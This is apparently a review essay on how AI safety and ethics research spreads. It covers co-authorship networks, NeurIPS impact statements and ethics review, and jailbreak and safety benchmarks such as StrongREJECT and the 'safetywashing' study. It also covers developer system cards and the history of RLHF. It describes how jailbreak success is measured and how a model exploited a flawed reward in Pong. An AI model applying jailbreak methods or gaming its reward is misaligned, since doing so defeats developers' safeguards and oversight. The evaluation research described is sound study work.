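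In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with about 51% if people in groups of these sizes had paired at random. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller counted people who work in both safety and ethics. These people made up 51% of the 4,564 authors. The three percentages agree exactly if every link is safety to safety, ethics to ethics or safety to ethics, with no mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice could make the two communities look more separate than they are.

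The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and Roytburg and Miller describe the connections between the two groups as extremely fragile. However, the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the few very prolific authors that research networks often have. Their measure of distance is more specific to the divide, with only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

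This network links safety and ethics researchers, who already work on the harms of AI. It doesn't include their links to the rest of machine learning, which determine whether safety ideas reach people who work on neither. Some of the authors whom Roytburg and Miller dropped may provide those links. About 78% of the original 20,690 authors had only one paper in the set. Many were probably students or newcomers, but others may publish mainly on different subjects and could carry safety methods into ordinary research. Mapping their other papers would show how many work mainly in other areas. Roytburg and Miller also used co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisier signal, so their results describe who collaborates. Two groups that rarely write together may still read each other's work.

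### The NeurIPS impact statement

Reading and collaboration are voluntary, so they mostly reach people who are already interested, but in 2020 NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that the section was not applicable, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

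*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arguments for and against requiring researchers to write impact statements. Researchers understand the limits of their own methods and may see a possible misuse years before a regulator does. Writing about it could lead them to work on a safeguard or choose a different project. Taken together, the statements could also show policymakers where the field agrees about a risk. But technical researchers usually have no training in predicting social effects. Poor statements could give false reassurance or make ethics look like something a paragraph can settle, and researchers who resent the task might become more hostile to ethics as a subject.

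An earlier experiment gave some reason for doubt. A British research funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, including effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues report that very few applicants discussed environmental effects and none discussed future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory accidents, and some later said they had felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

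Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online about the NeurIPS broader impact statement. About three-quarters had submitted a paper. Among the submitters, 84% wrote the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors, and a large majority spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed that the conference had ignored the statements when choosing papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

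Respondents were divided on the rule, and 56% disagreed with framing the requirement as a statement of broader impact. Some of them found the phrase too broad and did not necessarily oppose discussing harm. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued the rule because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The survey circulated through social media and research mailing lists, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Its 50 respondents are also too few to represent thousands of authors.

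When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements. Examples would clarify expectations but also make copying easier. One respondent predicted that statements would become a formality once authors could look to previous years' papers for "inspiration".

### What the authors wrote

The statements give a fuller picture than the survey. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected them from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". The rate was 2% for applications papers and 25% for theory papers, so three-quarters of theory papers included some discussion even though the rules made it easy to opt out.

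Most statements were short, with a median of 138 words. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing these issues. The statement shows that the rule allowed serious work, but it is poor evidence that the rule caused it, because a team with people assigned to such questions might have published the analysis anyway.

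Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see how authors balanced benefits and harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They acknowledge that this measure is crude, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any word for "positive". They also note that some authors discussed no negative effects and others wrote only about the impact on their technical field. The most common concerns included privacy, bias and robustness, so authors seem to have recognised harms their field had already discussed more often than they identified new ones.

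These results support much of the charge of boilerplate, although a short statement is not always thoughtless. A proof about an algorithm's speed, for example, may have no foreseeable effect worth describing. Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of the problem to incentives and guidance, because authors gained nothing by writing a good statement and the conference had told them little about what to include. They also caution against judging the idea by its first year.

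NeurIPS replaced the impact statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), announced the change in March 2021. Authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. They now had to complete a checklist that covered reproducibility and the treatment of data, and included an item on whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS (2021) described this as consolidating the previous year's effort. Because authors could now put the discussion anywhere in a paper, it was harder for anyone studying the results to find and compare.

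The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did, which also gave authors a new reason to leave it out. The organisers added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for more experiments instead.

### Ethics review

Alongside the statements, NeurIPS introduced an ethics review in 2020 that could affect whether it published a paper. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

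The following year, the organisers extended the review to every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The conference accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eventually met the conditions. It rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews. Bengio and colleagues describe the aim as education rather than policing, and say that some authors improved their papers considerably in response to the reviews.

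Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. In a separate experiment, two independent committees assessed the same 882 submissions. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they flagged only three of the same papers. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed slightly more than chance, but each flagged only about 13% of the papers the other flagged.

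The ethics reviewers disagreed too, splitting in 26% of the cases where two of them read the same flagged paper. In about 35%, both found no ethical issue. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others had missed papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the organisers found these papers late in the process with a keyword search. The search was evidently better than human reviewers at catching some clear violations, though it would be little use for judging how someone might misuse a new method.

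Most of the problems that Bengio and colleagues list concern privacy, consent, bias, surveillance and the treatment of data labelers. A few are closer to safety in the narrow sense, such as publishing attacks on a deployed system without warning its operator. The list does not include loss of control over advanced AI. Researchers who went through the process learned more about responsible conduct than about the subjects of most safety papers.

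### The rules in 2026 and their effect on research

The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider potential negative effects on society but does not require a "broader impacts" section. Any such discussion counts toward the nine-page limit, but the checklist does not. NeurIPS also asks researchers, in a code of ethics, to consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people, including through misuse. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

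Ethics reviewers still only advise. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its call for volunteers that the programme committee makes all acceptance decisions and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, the conference gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Authors therefore risk little by completing the checklist without thought.

The checklist has spread further than the separate statement did. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. False or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Starting with the EMNLP conference in 2025, ACL Rolling Review also publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Readers can now compare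 an author's answers with the paper, which gives authors more reason to answer carefully.

The spread of a rule doesn't show that it changes research. Abuhamad and Rheault measured attitudes, Ashurst and colleagues analysed texts, and Bengio and colleagues reported on decisions about papers, but none of them followed authors to their next projects. The clearest changes they document are in papers that NeurIPS accepted on the condition that their authors do something specific. There were eight such papers in 2021, fewer than one in a thousand submissions.

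Silva and Oduro's counts provide a rough check on whether the 2020 rule drew many researchers into work on harm. If it had, the share of ethics papers should have risen, but it stayed within a narrow range through 2025. Safety papers did become much more common, but mostly after 2023, when chat models were already in wide use, so the rule is unlikely to have caused most of that growth. It may have had other effects that a count of paper topics would miss, such as leading someone to choose a better dataset or abandon a surveillance project.

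Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors write their statements after finishing the research, whereas ethics boards approve medical experiments before they begin. A conference rule can therefore improve how authors describe a project, but it usually comes too late to change the project itself. Any larger benefit would have to appear in the authors' later work.

NeurIPS could test for that benefit. Its organisers already run randomised experiments on the review process every year. They could ask a random half of authors for a detailed discussion of possible harms, give the rest the ordinary checklist, and compare what the two groups publish over the next few years. Random assignment would deal with the selection problem. But co-authors would need to be in the same group, and many researchers submit papers with several different teams, so the organisers would have to randomise whole clusters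 of collaborators.

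## Benchmarks and code releases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different teams can compare models or methods on the same terms. It can influence researchers while they are still deciding what to build and how to test it, whereas they usually fill in a conference checklist after their experiments are over. Once someone has turned a safety worry into a benchmark, other researchers can work on it for ordinary professional reasons, such as beating the best published score, even if they don't share the worry. Reviewers can also insist that researchers run the standard test on a defence, even if they never agree on whether the defence is safe enough.

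A benchmark has two of the attributes that Rogers linked to fast adoption. Newcomers can try a safety method on a small scale, because the tasks and code are ready to download. They can also see the benefit as a better score, although that may not mean less harm.

### How StrongREJECT turned a worry into a score

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. By early 2024, many papers had reported jailbreaks with success rates near 100%. Each team tended to choose its own questions and definition of success, and many counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They built the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure whether a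 jailbreak produces anything an attacker could use.

StrongREJECT contains 313 forbidden requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. About 70% are new, and the rest come from earlier collections. Souly and colleagues kept a request only if leading models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. These criteria make answers easier to grade and ensure that publishing one reveals nothing hard to find. They also exclude the most dangerous knowledge, so the score poorly measures whether a model could give an attacker help that is hard to find elsewhere.

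A second language model grades each response. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales, because neither helps an attacker.

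To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate each of 1,361 responses and took the median. They compared these ratings with those from several automated graders, including the classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark released at almost the same time that covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.

| Grader | Average overstatement, on a 0–1 scale | Average error | Agreement with people on the ranking of jailbreaks |
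|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, general model with instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small specialised model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |

The phrase search greatly exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked and tended to rank weak ones above strong ones. StrongREJECT was much better than the phrase search but only slightly better than HarmBench, and the two graders' margins of error overlapped. A researcher choosing between them might reasonably have cared more about convenience than accuracy. With StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues could test a dozen jailbreaks on the full set of requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, and they released a free grader that runs on a single graphics card.

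### How other people used it

Researchers have used StrongREJECT's scoring rule outside its original setting. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied its instructions to requests from an older collection, with a different model as the grader. For one type of attack, a phrase search counted 96.0% of 150 cases as successes, while the StrongREJECT instructions counted 2.7%. When the team reviewed 50 responses from one model, 31 restated the request instead of answering it. Souly and colleagues had designed the rule to catch this fault, and it still did so more than two years after its release.

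A paper can therefore "use StrongREJECT" without using the benchmark's questions or its tested grader. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the original accuracy checks do not cover their version. They also note that the thesis their paper is based on left the rescaling step out of the formula.

Even under the same scoring rule, an attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for equally effective attacks.

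On its evaluations hub, OpenAI also listed StrongREJECT, which it called an academic jailbreak benchmark, among the tests for its models. This is direct evidence that a frontier developer adopted a published safety measurement, but not that the results changed any of its models.

### Which benchmarks run, and which get cited

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for what frequently cited safety benchmarks have in common. They collected all 31 they could find on three problems: jailbreaks (12), hallucination, or plausible but false output (13), and prompt injection, in which text inserted into a model's input hijacks its behaviour (6). The papers appeared between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the start of November 2024. For comparison, the team took 382 other papers on the same problems from four curated reading lists on the code-sharing site GitHub.

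Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code on a powerful server. They followed the authors' instructions and gave up after four hours. Chu and colleagues kept the better result of the two and reported the following shares of all 31 papers, from which the counts follow:

| Result | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public repository | 27 | 87% |
| Example code ran, with or without fixes | 21 | 68% |
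| Example code ran without modification | 12 | 39% |
| Flawless installation guide | 5 | 16% |
| Ethical guidance in the repository | 2 | 6% |

Of the 24 repositories that contained code, 12 ran as released, 9 ran after fixes, and 3 did not run. The other three repositories held only data or other material. Chu and colleagues write at one point that 61% of repositories needed modification, but that figure includes papers with no code to modify.

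Most of the faults were mundane, such as mismatched software versions and nonexistent file paths, but getting an example to run still took about two hours on average. Six repositories had problems because the software library for OpenAI's models had changed its commands, and the two testers fixed these problems differently. If other users also fix them differently, papers that name the same benchmark may use slightly different tests. The missing ethical guidance is also a concern. One widely cited repository contained 940 responses from successful jailbreaks with no warning about their use, although the accompanying paper discussed ethics.

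Benchmark papers came with code about twice as often as the comparison papers (87% against 44%). Their repositories also had more GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. However, other researchers did not cite benchmark papers significantly faster. This is some evidence that safety work does not attract more academic attention simply by taking the form of a benchmark. The comparison was demanding, though, because the other papers came from reading lists that favour well-known work.

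Within the 31 benchmarks, Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Papers with runnable code had a higher density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as did papers whose code ran without modification (p = 0.005). Papers whose code needed fixes did not differ significantly from those with no accessible code, but they also did not differ significantly from those whose code ran without modification. The results therefore do not establish that authors would gain citations by fixing their code.

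A paper's citation density correlated strongly with its authors' prominence, measured by the highest h-index among them (rank correlation 0.71). Someone with an h-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. Automated measures of code quality, such as a check for errors and poor style, did not correlate significantly with citations. However, a study of only 27 repositories has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or larger, and correcting for many comparisons raises that threshold. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for well-written code.

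Chu and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Well-known researchers may attract readers by reputation, or they may produce better benchmarks. They may also have assistants who can get the code working, which would create a link between working code and citations even if no reader ran it. Popularity could also lead to working code, since users of a popular repository report its faults and give its authors a reason to fix them. Chu and colleagues tested the code after the papers had gathered many of their citations. They found no significant correlation between maintenance and citations, which counts somewhat against this last explanation, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

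Citation density is also a weak measure of how much a benchmark is used. Souly and colleagues cite AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, partly to criticise it, noting that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, but they also reuse some of its other requests. A citation count does not distinguish criticism from reuse, and it omits engineers who run a benchmark privately and publish nothing. GitHub star density is another indirect measure, and its correlation with citation density among the 31 benchmarks was only 0.47. Reading the experiments in citing papers, or searching public code for each benchmark's files, would measure use more directly.

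### Shared evaluation software

Some of these failures occur because each team writes its own program for running tests. Shared evaluation software handles the parts these programs have in common. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released one such package, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a scorer that grades the answers. Inspect also connects to different companies' models and keeps detailed logs. A researcher can test a new model without rewriting the benchmark, or attach a better scorer to an old dataset.

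The companion collection, Inspect Evals, includes ready-to-run versions of StrongREJECT and many other benchmarks. As with the library default described earlier, the maintainers have already done the difficult work. Post-training libraries and toolkits for fairness and explanation have similarly made other methods easier to adopt.

Chu and colleagues' sample ended less than six months after Inspect's release, so their figures cannot show whether Inspect made benchmarks easier to reuse. Individual projects offer clearer examples of reuse. Souly and colleagues trained their small grader on roughly 15,000 responses, about 11,000 of which came from HarmBench. They could do this because the HarmBench team had released its data in a usable form.

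Users of shared benchmark software still decide how many attempts to allow, which safeguards to leave on and how to phrase the instructions. A mistake in the software would also affect everyone who relied on it, whereas separately written programs might produce different results that reveal it.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A safety benchmark can run without errors and be widely used while mostly measuring general ability. Developers could then raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common such benchmarks were. The title is their term for presenting general progress as progress on safety.

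They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

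Finally, they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth have swapped places. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer. A value near 1 therefore means that more capable models looked safer, and a negative value means that they looked less safe.

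| Benchmark | What researchers use it for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Experiments on supervising capable systems | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks on HarmBench | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
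| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a better score on them was weak evidence of work specifically on safety. HarmBench avoided this problem, since more capable models did somewhat worse on it. Under StrongREJECT's scoring rule, however, a weak model may look safe because its harmful answers are too poor to be useful.

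A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 70% confident scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while one that is always 95% confident scores 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on the same questions, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

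Developers can misuse a benchmark despite its creators' instructions. BBQ, a test of social bias, measures bias best with questions whose text leaves the answer open, where a biased model may rely on a stereotype. It also includes a control set whose text supplies the answer. Scores on the control set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented better scores on this set, rather than on the open questions, as a safety improvement.

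### Objections and later tests

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work on an online forum. A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations between safety benchmarks and capability described past models more than the benchmarks. More capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have applied more safety research to them. In that case, a benchmark could track real safety work and still correlate highly with capability. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing different models. Adamk, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the correlations depended on the models and did not establish causes, but defended them as a practical first guide to which problems would persist as models improved.

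Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If scores barely change from the weakest model to the strongest, a developer has little progress to advertise, even if the scores rank the models perfectly by capability. Adamk largely accepted this too.

The estimates are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low, but with 26 models, a measured 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The effective sample is even smaller because some models from the same company are related. The results for ETHICS and WMDP are far enough from 0.40 that this uncertainty doesn't change their classification, but some results closer to 0.40 might be classified differently with another set of models.

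Even when a high correlation is reliable, the benchmark may be measuring the wrong thing, or the safety problem may really shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues argue that in either case safety researchers should generally work on something else, because ordinary progress will raise the score without them. That advice is sound for problems such as simple factual mistakes, but riskier where a model improves on average and still fails in rare, serious cases that the benchmark doesn't contain.

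Ren and colleagues published their paper in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers can earn a major publication by building or criticising tests. They recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. This takes little effort when model results are already available, but a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

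In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks that test whether models recognize when a pictured situation makes a request dangerous. In one of them, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files. A rule that checked only whether an image's longest side exceeded 640 pixels classified 82.3% of cases correctly, tying or beating six of seven commercial models. On a corrected version of that benchmark, the rule did no better than chance. Image size was of little use on the other five benchmarks. Barrios and Barrios also found that a correct label did not guarantee a safe answer. One model labelled a scene with the user on a railway track as unsafe, but when asked about photographing trains, it gave camera settings and no warning.

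### What developers report

Frontier developers have reasons to report results on common capability tests, since customers and journalists use them to compare models. They report shared safety tests much less often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, checked seven prominent models against two lists of nine benchmarks:

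| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 possible results on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a StrongREJECT result. The 2024 and 2025 editions had described the same gap in reporting.

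According to Stanford HAI, companies run their own safety evaluations, hire people to attack their models and test for alignment, but rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks. Fairness tests are harder to standardise than mathematics tests, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. Jailbreak tests transfer more easily between products, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

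The choice of nine benchmarks also affects the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports covered several tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is not on Stanford HAI's list. So a developer can publish a good deal of safety testing and still have many empty cells in the table.

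Readers need more than a published score to interpret a test result. Reed and colleagues compared the three reports with STREAM, a checklist McCaslin helped write, which has 28 criteria for reporting such tests. The criteria ask for details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the performance of human experts. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report fully met eight, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question or stated what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard has changed reporting practice.

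OpenAI used, without explanation, a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so someone who read only OpenAI's results might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published results for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

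### System cards in late 2026

The newest system cards have moved further from public jailbreak benchmarks. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses OpenAI's own fixed set of prompts rather than StrongREJECT. AI attackers wrote the prompts, which cover biological, violent and cyber harms. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, to test whether the model also resisted unfamiliar attacks.

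In a second test, attackers could adapt over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted all *n* of an attacker's attempts, which addresses the problem of repeated attempts that Nguyen and colleagues describe. OpenAI gave responses worse scores if they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. This is close to StrongREJECT's central idea, but the resemblance does not establish where OpenAI's researchers got it.

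With private tests, developers can keep the questions out of training data and replace any test that has become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Its newer tests may soon become too easy as well. On one, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which leaves little room to detect further improvement.

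The drawback is that outsiders cannot compare companies. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests progress at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether Astra is safer than a Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI also warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, so even comparisons between its own models need care. Outside evaluations help somewhat. For example, OpenAI had the security company Gray Swan test Astra's resistance to prompt injection, and Anthropic had the evaluation group METR examine Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

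Public benchmarks are more firmly established in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitBench, which measures how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score is a warning about what the model could do, but it doesn't measure whether the model's safeguards would stop it. Because Astra already has the maximum score, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a more capable model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a private test from recently disclosed flaws because training data can contaminate public tests. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

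Safeguards can also make outside benchmark results harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic's safeguards sent some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate on those tasks was 17.6%, compared with 22.0% overall. The testers measured the product customers receive, but could not tell how capable Fable 5 was by itself. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards at any time, so someone who repeats the benchmark a month later may be testing a different system.

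## How learning from human feedback became standard practice

By mid-2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chat models. The method had entered modern AI in a 2017 paper about simulated robots and video games, which cited worries about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. RLHF is the clearest case of a method passing from safety research into ordinary machine learning. Its history is unusually easy to trace because several of the same people wrote the papers and built the products.

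### From video games to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a task like scrambling an egg. A simple formula may reward behaviour that nobody wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty to concerns that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values. The paper also gave a reason for the work that had little to do with safety, which was that researchers could use reinforcement learning on many more problems if they didn't have to write a formula for each one.

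In their experiments, a person watched two one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system was trained to maximise the reward this model predicted. Other researchers had been learning rewards from human comparisons for years, but on much simpler tasks.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, results on seven Atari games were mixed, and the system never got past the first level of one game. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward formula for backflips. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum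 wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reported an early example of a system exploiting a flawed reward model. When the researchers collected all the human comparisons of the system's behavior at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

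Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used the method to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the advantage arose because the models trained with feedback had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points.

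This took far more computing and human labour than the Atari experiments. Reinforcement learning for a model of 6.7 billion parameters took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, and contractors spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by long-term concerns about misaligned AI. They also hoped to persuade other machine-learning researchers to pay closer attention to whether their training objectives produced the behaviour they wanted. They released 64,832 of the comparisons for others to use.

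### How comparisons train a model

The reward model gives each response a number, *r*. To turn these numbers into a prediction about people's choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system in chess:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. For a gap of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

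Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

| Reward gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training penalizes the reward model heavily for a confident wrong prediction about which response a person prefers, and hardly at all for a confident correct one. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards settle at values that roughly match how often people prefer one kind of response to another.

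The language model then trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the quantity it maximises on average is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the better one 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

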